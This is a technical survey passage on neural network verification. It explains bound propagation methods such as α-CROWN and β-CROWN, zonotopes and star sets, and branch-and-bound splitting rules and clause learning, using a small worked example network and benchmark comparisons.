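The gradients come from auto_LiRPA, a library for "linear relaxation based perturbation analysis" (LiRPA). It runs the backward pass on general computation graphs, so users need not rederive the formulas for each architecture. According to Ladner and colleagues, it supports convolutional layers, residual connections, recurrent networks and Transformers. It is written in PyTorch, which can differentiate the bounds automatically, as it does a training loss. α,β-CROWN uses auto_LiRPA for all its linear bounds.

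### The same bounds from LP duality

The slopes also have a second meaning, which explains how close the bounds from propagation can come to those from the linear program. A verifier can prove a bound on y by multiplying the program's inequalities by non-negative numbers and adding them, as in the Farkas certificates of the previous section. The *dual* of a linear program is the problem of finding the multipliers that give the best bound. Any valid multipliers give a sound bound, and the best ones give exactly the optimum of the original program.

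Step 2 of the backward pass chooses such multipliers. If c is positive, it adds c times the upper edge of the triangle. If c is negative, it combines the two lower edges, a ≥ z and a ≥ 0, with weights α and 1 − α, which gives a ≥ αz.

*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) derives this dual for the triangle relaxation and shows that it has the form of a network that runs backwards, much like the one that computes gradients in training, with the slopes α as its only free variables. Wong and Kolter set each slope to u/(u − l), as in Fast-Lin, instead of optimising it. This makes the backward pass linear and fast enough to repeat throughout training, which was their purpose. The MNIST network that Tjeng and colleagues verified fastest came from this kind of training.

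Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, extended the result to a general class of relaxations that treat one layer at a time. They proved that, under mild conditions, the best dual bound equals the optimum of the relaxed problem. They also proved that taking the dual of the original problem, with the exact ReLUs instead of triangles, gives the same bound, although other researchers had hoped it would give a tighter one.

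Therefore, with fixed l and u, even the best slopes can only match the linear program's bound. In the example, the smallest y that the triangles allow is 0, and α = 0 reaches it.

### Improving the bounds on hidden units

α-CROWN can nevertheless beat a linear program whose l and u came from an earlier, cruder calculation. The bounds on hidden units also depend on slopes, namely those of the layers before them. When the verifier adjusts these slopes, it tightens l and u, and the triangles in later layers shrink. An LP solver cannot do this within one program, because the upper edge contains l and u in its coefficients, and treating them as variables would make the constraint nonlinear.

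Suppose the example network has a third ReLU with input z3 = y, and the new output is w = a3 − a1 − a2. Since y is never negative, a3 always equals y and w is always 0. If the verifier computes the bounds on z3 with α = 1, it gets −2 and 3, so it treats the third ReLU as unstable. The upper edge of its triangle is a3 ≤ 0.6y + 1.2, which gives w ≤ 1.2 − 0.4y. The triangles allow y = 0, so a linear program with these bounds proves only that w is at most 1.2.

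If the verifier instead lowers the slopes of the first two ReLUs to 0, the lower bound on z3 rises to 0. The third ReLU is then active, so a3 = y, and the backward pass gives w ≤ 0.

An LP solver would find the same lower bound of 0 if the verifier also ran it on z3. Solving LPs for every hidden unit, using each layer's bounds to compute the next layer's, always gives bounds at least as tight as α-CROWN's. But this is slow, so most LP-based verifiers used bounds that were faster to compute for the hidden units.

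Xu and colleagues plotted the effect for one problem. When a simple rule set the slopes, propagation gave a much weaker bound than a linear program built on the same l and u. Briefly optimising the slopes made the propagated bound tighter than the linear program's. A new linear program built from the improved l and u gave a bound only slightly tighter than α-CROWN's.

### DeepPoly, zonotopes and star sets

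Several other methods propagate sets of possible values through the network. They differ in which relationships between the values they keep.

*DeepPoly* performs essentially the same calculation as CROWN. It keeps one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound for each unit and substitutes these bounds backwards to the inputs. Using a single lower bound for each ReLU makes the relaxation looser than the triangle relaxation, but the lower and upper bounds can have different slopes.

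A *zonotope* describes every value in a layer as a linear function of shared variables that each range from −1 to 1. Since the variables are shared, the zonotope keeps track of how the values depend on each other, and a linear layer transforms it exactly. At an unstable ReLU, however, the upper and lower lines must be parallel. With the usual slope of u/(u − l), the zonotope replaces the ReLU with

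a = u·z/(u − l) + h + h·e, where h = −ul/(2(u − l))

and e is a new variable between −1 and 1. In the example this gives a1 = z1/2 + 0.5 + 0.5e1, and similarly for a2, so y = x1 + 1 + 0.5(e1 + e2). The range of y is [−1, 3]. The lower limit is the same as for α = 0.5 in CROWN, because the lower line has that slope. In return, a single forward pass produces the bounds for all units, without a separate backward pass from each layer. The number of variables grows with every unstable ReLU.

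*Star sets* also express the values as linear functions of shared variables, but they allow arbitrary linear constraints on these variables. A star set can therefore keep all three edges of every triangle. Star sets can also represent the network exactly if the verifier splits each set in two at every unstable ReLU. But finding a unit's range requires solving a linear program, so the method is much slower than the others.

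For the example network, all of these methods improve on the upper limit from intervals, but some are worse on the lower limit:

| Method | Range of y |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [0, 4] |
| Zonotope | [−1, 3] |
| CROWN with its own slope rule | [−2, 3] |
| α-CROWN | [0, 3] |
| Star set with triangles | [0, 3] |
| True range | [0, 2] |

Since all the ranges are sound, a verifier can run several methods and keep the tighter limit on each side.

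All these methods are in current use. In the 2026 competition described by Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT, which uses several kinds of zonotope, came third. Its developers state that it accounts for floating-point rounding when it runs on a CPU. CORA, in sixth place, pushes batches of zonotopes through the network on a GPU. NNV (fifth) and nnenum (eleventh) use star sets. NNV first tries a cheaper approximation and moves to exact star sets only if that fails. NNV ran all its sound methods on the CPU, and nnenum ran on a machine without a GPU.

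One competition entry, SuperSimple, tested how far propagation gets without any search. It first runs a standard attack to look for a counterexample, then tries CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if the bounds are still too weak. It came ninth of the 13 tools, on a machine without a GPU. It finished ahead of nnenum, but nnenum entered only twelve benchmarks while SuperSimple attempted every one in the competition, so the ranking is weak evidence of which method is stronger.

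### Measured speed and tightness

Xu and colleagues compared propagation with linear programming inside a complete verifier. The problems came from CIFAR-10 networks with about 3,000 to 6,000 ReLUs, with a limit of one hour per problem. The baseline was BaBSR, the LP-based verifier of Bunel and colleagues, and every version in the table chose the ReLUs to split in nearly the same way. The times are averages:

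| Method of computing bounds | Smallest network, easy problems | Smallest network, hard problems | Deepest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs (BaBSR) | 522 s | 2,875 s | 2,855 s |
| Propagation with fixed slopes, in batches | 587 s | 3,014 s | 2,999 s |
| Optimised slopes, one split at a time | 94 s | 1,384 s | 287 s |
| Optimised slopes, in batches | 12 s | 634 s | 82 s |

With fixed slopes, the bounds were so loose that the verifier was slightly slower than with linear programs, even though it ran on fast hardware and processed hundreds of subproblems at once. Optimising the slopes made it faster than with linear programs, and batching saved more time. On the easy problems, the full method examined 2,589 subproblems on average, compared with 585 for BaBSR, but it took only about 0.005 seconds per subproblem, compared with 0.9 for BaBSR.

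Xu and colleagues report that their method was much faster than BaBSR even when they restricted it to a single CPU core, which is what BaBSR used for its linear programs. The full method also used a GPU. The best LP-based verifier in the study used a trained network to choose its splits. The full method was about 20 times as fast as that verifier on the deepest network, but only twice as fast on the hard problems. It ran out of time on 13.0% of the hard problems, compared with 15.6% for the verifier, so its extra speed let it finish only a few more of them.

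Zhou and colleagues' more recent GPU routine had a much larger speed advantage over Gurobi, as the second section described. The routine also uses linear bounds from propagation, but it solves a different problem from α-CROWN, so its comparison with Gurobi doesn't measure α-CROWN's speed.

Solving the linear programs exactly would not have helped much. Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to solve them, including those for the hidden units, on a range of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The largest pixel change they could prove safe this way was only slightly larger than with Wong and Kolter's bound, which uses fixed slopes. The smallest change with which an attack succeeded was consistently 1.5 to 5 times larger than the largest change proven safe.

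This result need not contradict Xu and colleagues' finding that fixed slopes are too loose to be useful, because the two studies measured different things. Bounds usually get much worse as the allowed pixel change grows, so a clearly better bound at one size may only slightly increase the largest change that can be proved safe. But in a search over phases, a better bound on a subproblem can make all the splits below it unnecessary.

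Most of the remaining gap comes from the triangles, which limit every method in this section. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) avoids this limit by relaxing each ReLU together with its inputs, an approach covered in a later section. In Chiu and colleagues' geometric description, the slopes of α-CROWN are flexible enough to lose no precision for any box of z values, but the box contains combinations that no input produces. In the example, the pairs (z1, z2) that inputs can produce form a diamond that fills only half of the square [−2, 2] × [−2, 2].

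The loss can be far greater in higher dimensions. If the true set is a ball in n dimensions, the corners of the surrounding box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or about 55 times for a layer with 3,000 units. Sets of this shape arise when the specification limits the total (Euclidean) size of a change instead of the change to each pixel. Chiu and colleagues found α-CROWN much weaker for these specifications. Semidefinite programming gives tighter relaxations for them, but on their own these become impractical beyond about 10,000 neurons, while bound propagation handles networks with millions.

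## Splitting on phases with branch and bound

A complete verifier has to close the gap that the triangles leave, and most do it by *branch and bound*. This method divides the problem into cases, computes a bound for each case, and divides a case further only if its bound is too weak. A *subproblem* is the original problem together with the phases chosen so far. The verifier keeps a list of open subproblems, which at first contains only the original problem, and repeats these steps:

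1. Take a subproblem from the list and compute an upper bound on y for it.
2. If the bound is below the property's limit, drop the subproblem, because it contains no counterexample.
3. Otherwise, run the network on a few promising inputs, such as the worst corner from the backward pass. If one of them violates the property, stop and report it.
4. If none does, pick an unstable ReLU and put two new subproblems on the list, one with the ReLU active and one with it inactive.

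If the list becomes empty, the property holds.

Bunel and colleagues showed in 2017 that several earlier verifiers are versions of this loop, although they looked very different. The verifiers differ in how they choose the next subproblem, how they split it and how they compute bounds. Planet, for example, lets a SAT solver choose the splits and computes bounds from triangle relaxations that it builds only once. Reluplex splits on ReLUs that it has repaired too often and gets its bounds from the simplex equations. Bunel and colleagues then combined the better parts of existing methods, and some combinations were almost a hundred times as fast as the best previous verifier.

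Their general version of the loop finds the optimum. It tracks the best output found so far and the best output that the open subproblems still allow, and stops when the two are nearly equal. Verification is easier because it only requires comparing each bound with a fixed limit. Bunel and colleagues also add layers to the network that merge several conditions into one output. For an MNIST image, a max-pooling unit that takes the highest score among the wrong digits can replace nine searches with one.

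If the property is false, taking the subproblems in a good order can lead the verifier to a counterexample early, but the order hardly matters if the property is true, because the verifier then has to close every subproblem. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Oliva, a verifier that first tries the subproblems it rates most likely to contain a counterexample. Oliva found 44 counterexamples in 500 problems, while α,β-CROWN found seven, but it proved only 284 properties, compared with 364 for α,β-CROWN.

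### The tree for the example network

With bounds from CROWN, the search on the example network looks like this:

```
no phases chosen            y ≤ 3
|
+-- ReLU 1 inactive         y ≤ 2   closed
|
+-- ReLU 1 active           y ≤ 3
    |
    +-- ReLU 2 inactive     y ≤ 2   closed
    |
    +-- ReLU 2 active       y ≤ 2   closed
```

If ReLU 1 is inactive, y equals a2, which is at most z2/2 + 1 and therefore at most 2. If ReLU 1 is active, then

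y ≤ z1 + z2/2 + 1 = 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1,

which is still 3 at the corner (1, 1). The network outputs only 2 there, so the corner is not a counterexample and the verifier splits on ReLU 2. Both new subproblems are linear, with y = x1 + x2 if ReLU 2 is inactive and y = 2x1 if it is active, and neither can exceed 2.

Three leaves are enough for the four triangles of the input square, because the leaf "1 inactive" covers both the left and the bottom triangle.

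### Completeness and the final linear program

Each split fixes another ReLU, so with n unstable ReLUs no path in the tree has more than n splits. Once all n are fixed, the network is linear on the subproblem's inputs. If the verifier can bound a linear function exactly on those inputs, it either closes the subproblem or finds a counterexample, so the loop is complete for ReLU networks.

CROWN on its own does not enforce the input constraints that come with each phase assignment. When the search makes a ReLU active, the backward pass uses a = z but still bounds the output over the whole input box, including inputs for which z is negative. Suppose the example network has a third ReLU with z3 = x1 + 0.5, the output is w = a1 + a2 − a3, and the property is that w stays below 1. The true maximum is 0.5, so the property holds. If the search splits on ReLU 3 first, it may reach the case in which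 ReLUs 1 and 2 are active and ReLU 3 is inactive. No input belongs to this case, because the first two phases require x1 ≥ 0 and the third requires x1 ≤ −0.5. CROWN nevertheless computes w = 2x1 and returns an upper bound of 2. No unstable ReLU is left to split, and the corner x1 = 1 is not a counterexample because the network outputs 0.5 there.

A linear program that includes the three phase constraints has no solution, which immediately shows that no input satisfies all three. Xu and colleagues therefore needed an LP solver as a last resort to make their verifier complete, although they used propagation for nearly all of the verification.

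### Split constraints in bound propagation

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a way to include the phase constraints in the backward pass. Their method, β-CROWN, gives each split a multiplier β ≥ 0. A case on its own shows how this works. Take the function 2x1 + x2 on the box where both inputs lie between −1 and 1, with the added constraint x1 + x2 ≤ 0. Without the constraint, the largest value is 3, at the corner (1, 1). Since x1 + x2 is never positive on the allowed inputs, subtracting β(x1 + x2) can only raise the function there:

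2x1 + x2 ≤ 2x1 + x2 − β(x1 + x2) = (2 − β)x1 + (1 − β)x2.

The right-hand side is at most |2 − β| + |1 − β| on the box. This bound is 3 for β = 0 and 2 for β = 0.5. For any β from 1 to 2 it is 1, which is the true maximum, attained at (1, −1). For β above 2, the bound is looser but still valid.

In a network, the verifier makes this change at every ReLU that the search has split. For an upper bound, it adds βz if the ReLU is active and subtracts βz if it is inactive. The formula for the coefficients in the backward pass becomes

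c′_i = Σ_j (c_j · s_j + σ_j · β_j) · W_ji,

where σ_j is 1 for an active split, −1 for an inactive one and 0 for a ReLU that the search has not split. The constant d′ gains σ_j · β_j · b_j for each split. With all β at 0, this is the ordinary CROWN pass, and for fixed multipliers it costs about the same. The verifier improves the β values by gradient steps, together with the slopes α, and as in α-CROWN it can stop after any step.

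The multipliers can also expose an empty case. In the network with three ReLUs, give ReLUs 1 and 2 the multiplier β and ReLU 3 the multiplier 2β. The extra terms are

β(x1 + x2) + β(x1 − x2) − 2β(x1 + 0.5) = −β,

so w ≤ 2x1 − β ≤ 2 − β. Any β above 1 proves the property in this case, and as β grows the bound falls without limit, which can only happen if no input satisfies the constraints. The multipliers are the same kind of certificate as in Farkas' lemma.

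Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed l and u, the best α and β give exactly the optimum of the linear program with the split constraints. This makes the loop complete without an LP solver, but the proof assumes the best multipliers, and the implementation takes only a few gradient steps towards them. β-CROWN can also give tighter bounds than that linear program by optimising l and u of the hidden units, as α-CROWN does. Giving every hidden unit its own variables would create too many, so the units in a layer share them.

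The next table gives average times on three CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 problems each and a time limit of one hour. The percentages are the shares of problems that timed out. FSB and BaBSR are rules for choosing which ReLU to split.

| Verifier | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs, BaBSR | 2,368 s (36%) | 2,871 s (49%) | 2,751 s (39%) |
| Xu and colleagues, without β | 695 s (17%) | 496 s (9%) | 106 s (1%) |
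| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 s (6%) | 118 s (3%) | 6.1 s (0%) |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 s (3%) | 78 s (2%) | 5.7 s (0%) |

The first two rows are results that those verifiers' developers had reported, so differences in hardware and programming may account for part of the improvement. On the deep network, β-CROWN with BaBSR examined 205 subproblems on average, compared with 2,455 for the verifier without β, which suggests that the tighter bounds helped a great deal. On the base network, it examined about 510,000 subproblems, compared with 120,000 for the older verifier, but much of the gain came from spending less than a tenth of the time on each.

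A complete verifier also works well as an incomplete one when stopped early, because the weakest bound among the remaining subproblems holds for the whole problem. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, Wang and colleagues proved robustness for 70.5% of 200 images, taking an average of 21 seconds per image. A method based on semidefinite programming had proved robustness for 43.4% and taken more than 20 hours per image. An attack showed that no verifier could exceed 76.5%.

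### Choosing the ReLU to split

The choice of which ReLU to split does not affect soundness, but a poor choice near the top of the tree can double the remaining work. Ideally, fixing the ReLU to either phase gives much better bounds. In the backward pass, an unstable ReLU with a positive coefficient c adds the constant −c·ul/(u − l) to the upper bound, and fixing the phase removes this constant. The split also changes the slope of the bounding line, so the constant alone does not determine the improvement.

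The BaBSR rule estimates the improvement from splitting on each unstable ReLU, using the ReLU's bounds, its influence on the output and the biases. It then splits on the ReLU with the highest estimate. This takes little compute because the verifier doesn't bound the new subproblems before choosing a split. Bunel and colleagues designed the rule for convolutional networks, on which earlier rules often failed.

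*Filtered smart branching* (FSB) uses BaBSR's estimates only to shortlist candidates. It provisionally splits on each one, computes bounds for the resulting subproblems, and keeps the candidate that improves the bounds most. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, this reduced the average number of subproblems from about 510,000 to 208,000 on the base network and from 205 to 41 on the deep one. The time on the deep network barely changed, because computing the trial bounds took almost as much time as it saved.

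Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, extend the trial to two levels of splits. Since this is expensive, their verifiers do it only near the top of the tree and then return to the usual rule. In α,β-CROWN, the method takes 15 candidates from BaBSR and gives each the score

S0 + λ · S⁺S⁻/(S⁺ + S⁻ + 1),

where S0 measures the immediate improvement in the bounds, S⁺ and S⁻ are the scores of the two resulting subproblems, and λ is 0.5. The product favours balanced splits, which matters because a proof has to close both sides. The version for Marabou counts how many other ReLUs become stable in each subproblem. A split that fixes nine ReLUs on one side and one on the other scores 9/11, or about 0.8, while a split that fixes five on each side scores 25/11, or about 2.3.

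Trial splits can also yield facts that hold without the split. If another ReLU is active in both subproblems, it must be active in the original problem, and Marabou records this. The same deduction is sound in α,β-CROWN. CROWN's bounds can become looser after a split, which might make the deduction less useful, but they remain valid. Davis and colleagues call the step unsound there because of this loosening, and leave it out.

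Lookahead produced its largest gain in the study on 235 problems with specifications based on activation patterns, increasing the number that Marabou solved from 30 to 47 when the base rule was BaBSR. With a lookahead depth setting of four or six instead of five, Marabou solved 36 of these problems. On the MNIST networks, the change from adding lookahead ranged from three fewer problems solved to eleven more, depending on the network and the base rule.

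The effect on α,β-CROWN was smaller but more consistent. On six image networks, it solved problems that required a search 15% to 24% faster on average with lookahead than with FSB, and solved 413 of them instead of 411. On easy problems, the overhead of lookahead can outweigh the benefit. Lookahead increased Marabou's time on one problem from 0.22 seconds to 2.48 seconds, but reduced its time on another from 538 seconds to 66.

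### Using the false counterexample

Li and colleagues choose the ReLU by looking at the input where the bound fails. Their rule computes the worst corner from the backward pass and follows the network's values there. For an upper bound, a ReLU with coefficient c > 0 and pre-activation z* at this corner gets the score

c · (u(z* − l)/(u − l) − max(z*, 0)).

This is the error of the triangle's upper edge at that point, weighted by its influence on the bound. ReLUs with a negative coefficient score 0, because α-CROWN can already adjust the slopes of their lower lines.

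In the example network, (1, 1) is a worst corner. There z1 is 2, where the upper edge meets the true graph, so ReLU 1 scores 0. At the same corner z2 is 0, where the upper edge allows an output of 1 instead of the true 0, so ReLU 2 scores 1. Splitting on ReLU 1 would leave this false output in place, as the bound of 3 for "1 active" showed. Li and colleagues give another case, in which a rule based on the width of the bounds would pick the ReLU with the smaller error. A ReLU with bounds −2 and 18 has an error of 1 at z* = 8, while one with bounds −4 and 4 has an error of 2 at z* = 0.

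They built the rule into α,β-CROWN and compared it with the two established rules. Each cell gives the average number of splits and the average time:

| Network | BaBSR | Li and colleagues | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 deep | 1,699; 9.8 s | 8; 7.1 s | 6; 10.3 s |
| CIFAR-10 wide | 33,533; 25.2 s | 52,884; 30.9 s | 19,768; 19.6 s |
| CIFAR-10 base | 63,474; 40.7 s | 48,757; 29.4 s | 34,936; 26.1 s |
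| MNIST convolutional | 911; 8.5 s | 996; 9.6 s | 651; 8.4 s |

The new rule is clearly better than BaBSR on the deep network and worse on the wide one. FSB needs the fewest splits on all four networks and has the shortest average time on three of them. The new rule has better median times on all three CIFAR-10 networks, so it is faster on a typical problem but does badly on a few hard ones.

Leaving out the negative coefficients was important. When Li and colleagues also counted the errors of the lower lines, the average number of splits on the base network rose from 578 to 43,855 on the problems that both versions solved.

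### Fixing several phases at once

BMiner, by Ren and colleagues, keeps FSB's scores but does not compute a bound after every split. The bound usually improves with each phase fixed down a path from the root of the tree, until it proves the property. Ren and colleagues call the depth at which this first happens the *verdict boundary*. BMiner fixes the phases of several of the highest-scoring ReLUs at once and jumps to the estimated depth of this boundary.

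The better of its two versions predicts this depth by assuming the bound improves steadily. For example, if the bound exceeds the limit by 6 at the top and by 2 after four phases, it has improved by 1 per phase, so the method next tries a depth of 6. If the guess is wrong, the new bound gives a better estimate, and a binary search finds the exact boundary. The other version first tries depths that grow exponentially.

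Suppose the three phases "1 active, 2 active, 3 active" turn out to be enough. The verifier still has to examine "1 inactive", "1 active, 2 inactive" and "1 active, 2 active, 3 inactive". It has skipped only computing the bounds for "1 active" and "1 active, 2 active".

On 500 problems from two MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks, the prediction method reduced α,β-CROWN's average time by 17% to 29%, depending on the network. The largest reduction was 44.7%, and in the worst case the time rose by 16.7% because the method jumped too far. The exponential version saved only about 4%. Most of the benefit came from long paths. On paths with 16 to 40 splits, the prediction method computed about six bounds to find the boundary, compared with about eleven for the exponential version.

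Optimised slopes can make a bound worse after a split, which could mislead such a search. Ren and colleagues checked how often this happens in α,β-CROWN. On four of the five networks, more than 97% of the paths had bounds that never got worse, but on the larger MNIST network only 72% did. The more serious limitation is that all the tests ran on an eight-core CPU. Skipping bounds might save less time on a GPU, which computes them in batches.

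### Splitting the input box

A verifier can split an input's range in half instead of fixing a phase. Each half is still a box, so bound propagation needs no multipliers, and the smaller range tightens the bounds of every ReLU in the network.

For the example network, splitting x1 at 0 gives y ≤ 1.33 on the left half and y ≤ 2.67 on the right. Splitting the right half at 0.5 gives bounds of 1.8 and 2.4, which completes the proof with three boxes, the same as the number of leaves in the phase tree.

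The number of inputs largely determines whether splitting inputs or ReLUs works better. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so halving each one's range produces 32 boxes, each with much tighter bounds on all 300 ReLUs. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. Halving one pixel's range barely changes the bounds, and halving every pixel's range would produce 2^784 boxes. Because input splitting works better on ACAS Xu, Li and colleagues left it out of their tests of rules for choosing ReLUs. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks, while CORA combines both.

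Input splitting has trouble when a property holds with little or no margin. If the property in the example were that y stays below 2.1, the phase tree would be unchanged, since its leaves all have a bound of 2. Halving x1 repeatedly would take six boxes, the last of them 1/16 wide. If the property were that y never exceeds 2, which is also true, halving would never finish. Every box around the corner (1, 1), however small, contains inputs with z2 above 0 and others with z2 below 0, so ReLU 2 stays unstable and the triangle relaxation allows y slightly above 2. A verifier that splits only inputs needs either a positive margin or a way to fix phases at the end.

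### Shrinking subproblems with linear constraints

Zhou and colleagues' Clip-and-Verify, which uses a linear bound to shrink the input box, also works on the subproblems created by either kind of split.

In the branch "1 active" of the example, CROWN gave y ≤ 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1. A counterexample needs y ≥ 2.5, so 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 must be at least 1.5. Since x2 is at most 1, this requires x1 ≥ 2/3, and since x1 is at most 1, it requires x2 ≥ 0. On the smaller box, z2 lies between −1/3 and 1. The upper edge for ReLU 2 becomes a2 ≤ 0.75z2 + 0.25, and therefore

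y ≤ 1.75x1 + 0.25x2 + 0.25 ≤ 2.25.

This closes the branch without a split on ReLU 2.

Shrinking the box does not help with every constraint. The inequality x1 + x2 ≤ 0 from the β-CROWN case cuts the square along its diagonal, so each input can still take any value from −1 to 1. The method keeps such inequalities and uses them directly when it bounds the hidden units. The calculation is the same as before, with one multiplier for one constraint. The bound |2 − β| + |1 − β| is piecewise linear, with breakpoints at β = 1 and β = 2, so it must reach its minimum at one of them. More inputs give more breakpoints, one for each ratio of coefficients. The verifier sorts them and finds the best β exactly, without gradient steps.

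Clipping removed more than half of the subproblems on the ACAS Xu benchmark. The α,β-CROWN team also used it to verify neural Lyapunov functions, which are used to prove that a controlled system returns to a stable state. According to the team's own description, which Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, clipping cut both the problem size and the total running time by more than half.

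## Learning from phase assignments already ruled out

Branch and bound discards a subproblem once its bound is low enough to prove that no counterexample has that combination of phases. But the search may have to prove the same thing again elsewhere in the tree.

Suppose the example network has a third input x3, also between −1 and 1, and a ReLU with z3 = x3 that adds 0.1·a3 to the output. The largest y is now 2.1, so the property still holds. If the verifier splits on ReLU 3 first, it builds the same three-leaf tree twice, once with ReLU 3 active and once with it inactive. Splitting first on twenty such ReLUs, with weights small enough to keep the property true, would turn the three leaves into about three million. A good splitting rule avoids ReLUs this irrelevant, but in a trained network many ReLUs matter a little, and no rule can identify in advance which of them the proof needs.

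Recording the closed branch does not by itself prevent the repetition. Suppose the verifier closes "3 active, 1 inactive" and records the clause (not p3 or p1). In the other half of the tree, ReLU 3 is inactive, so the clause is already true and forces no phases. The same is true of any clause that lists every split on the path to the closed branch, because every other branch takes the opposite phase at one of those splits. The clause becomes useful only if the verifier drops phases that the conflict did not need, restarts with a different order of splits, or moves on to another query. Here, dropping ReLU 3 leaves the clause (p1), which closes "1 inactive" everywhere.

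### The same fact as a clause and as a cut

Suppose the verifier has closed the branch "1 active, 2 inactive" of the original example network. We can write this as the clause (not p1 or p2). If the search later makes ReLU 1 active, unit propagation makes ReLU 2 active without computing a bound.

The verifier can also write the fact as a linear inequality over the variables δ of the mixed-integer encoding, which are 1 for an active ReLU and 0 for an inactive one:

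δ1 + (1 − δ2) ≤ 1.

An inequality that removes points from a relaxation but no counterexamples is a *cutting plane*, or *cut*. For whole-number values, the clause and the cut exclude the same assignment:

| ReLU 1 | ReLU 2 | (not p1 or p2) | δ1 + (1 − δ2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | true | 1 |
| active | inactive | false | 2 |
| inactive | active | true | 0 |
| inactive | inactive | true | 1 |

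For a closed branch with k phases, the cut adds δ for each active ReLU and 1 − δ for each inactive one. This sum must be at most k − 1.

Only the cut also restricts fractional values of δ. At the input (1, 1), the relaxation reaches y = 3 with δ1 = 1 and δ2 = 0.5. The left side of the cut is then 1.5, so the cut excludes this solution. But it does not lower the bound, because the relaxation also reaches y = 3 at (1, 0) with δ1 = δ2 = 0.75. The left side is then exactly 1, which the cut allows.

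The branch "both active" gives a more useful cut, δ1 + δ2 ≤ 1. The encoding contains a1 ≤ 2δ1 and a2 ≤ 2δ2, so

y = a1 + a2 ≤ 2(δ1 + δ2) ≤ 2.

If the verifier adds this cut to the original problem, one bound covers all remaining assignments and completes the proof. The matching clause, (not p1 or not p2), leaves the bound at 3 until the search fixes one of the two phases. The cut removes some real inputs, such as (1, 0), where both ReLUs are active. This is sound because the verifier has already shown that none of these inputs is a counterexample.

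Long cuts are weak. With 16 phases, the terms have to average more than 15/16 before the cut excludes a point.

### NeuralSAT

Planet already learned clauses, but it computed its triangles only once. NeuralSAT, which Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023) introduced in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, combines clause learning with bounds that it recomputes for each partial assignment. It repeats these steps:

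1. *Propagation.* Unit propagation sets every phase that the clauses force. If they force a ReLU to be both active and inactive, there is a conflict.
2. *Bound check.* A linear program checks whether any allowed input fits the chosen phases and narrows the input ranges. Bound propagation with auto_LiRPA then bounds the output. If no violation is possible, there is a conflict. Otherwise, NeuralSAT also sets the phase of any other ReLU that the new bounds have made stable.
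3. *Decision.* If there is no conflict, the FSB rule picks a ReLU without a phase, and NeuralSAT gives it a random one. Each decision starts a new *level*.
4. *Conflict analysis.* After a conflict, NeuralSAT works out which decisions led to it, adds a clause that forbids them together, and backtracks. If the conflict does not depend on any decision, the property holds.
5. *Restart.* After 300 branches or 50 seconds, for example, NeuralSAT discards all decisions, keeps the clauses, and begins again with a different order of splits.

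On the example network, NeuralSAT can prove the property using the same clauses as Planet, (p2) and (p1). If it first tries ReLU 2 as inactive and then ReLU 1, each conflict involves only one decision, so the clauses need no filtering.

An example from Duong and colleagues shows how the bound check can fix further phases. The inputs satisfy −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −2 ≤ x2 ≤ 2, and the two pre-activations are x1 + x2 − 1 and −0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1. Making the first ReLU active requires x1 + x2 ≥ 1, so x2 must be at least 0. The second pre-activation is then at least 0.5, so that ReLU is active too. Checking every ReLU in this way added about 4% to the running time on average.

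Conflict analysis can remove irrelevant decisions from a clause. Take these four clauses:

- (not p1 or p2)
- (not p1 or p3 or p5)
- (not p2 or p4)
- (not p3 or not p4)

Suppose NeuralSAT has made ReLU 5 inactive at level 3 and now makes ReLU 1 active at level 6. The first three clauses then force ReLUs 2, 3 and 4 to be active, which contradicts the fourth. NeuralSAT starts from the fourth clause and replaces each forced phase with the phases that forced it. ReLU 3 is active because ReLU 1 is active and ReLU 5 is inactive. ReLU 4 is active because ReLU 2 is active, which in turn follows from ReLU 1 being active. The result is the new clause (not p1 or p5). It doesn't include the decisions at levels 4 and 5, so NeuralSAT undoes them and returns to level 3, where the new clause immediately forces ReLU 1 to be inactive.

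Conflict analysis works when the clauses themselves produce the conflict. When a bound produces it, the analysis has no chain of clauses to follow, and Duong and colleagues do not describe how to determine which phases the bound depended on. The resulting clause contains all the decisions on the path, so it can help only after a restart.

The results fit this explanation. Duong and colleagues tested NeuralSAT on 60 hard problems from CIFAR networks, with 30 minutes per problem and at most three restarts. It proved 58 with restarts and 38 without. But the median number of decisions fell by only 9%, so restarts may help mainly by rescuing a few searches that began with bad splits. Splitting in a new order could do that without any learned clauses. Duong and colleagues expect restarts alone to help little, but they did not test a version that restarts and discards its clauses.

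α,β-CROWN uses the same library as NeuralSAT to compute bounds but did not learn clauses. On five benchmarks, including these 60 problems, α,β-CROWN proved 452 properties and found 133 counterexamples, while NeuralSAT proved 411 and found 136. α,β-CROWN's developers had tuned about ten parameters for each benchmark, whereas NeuralSAT used the same settings throughout. Clause learning therefore, at best, made an untuned prototype competitive with α,β-CROWN.

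On the largest network, with 62,464 neurons, the clauses had 16 phases on average. A clause of that length rules out 2^62,448 assignments, as Duong and colleagues point out, but this is only one in 65,536 of all assignments. The clause also cannot force a phase until the search has fixed the other 15.

### Shorter clauses

Planet shortened its clauses by elastic filtering, which requires solving a series of linear programs. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) found this too slow to do during the search, so *DeepCDCL* moves it to separate threads. Ten threads search with Marabou while ten others shorten the conflicts and put the resulting clauses in a shared pool. The analysis threads work only on the most recent closed paths. Before shortening a conflict, they check that the linear program with all the chosen phases is infeasible. It may be feasible because it starts from the network's initial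 constraints, while the search may have closed the path using tighter bounds.

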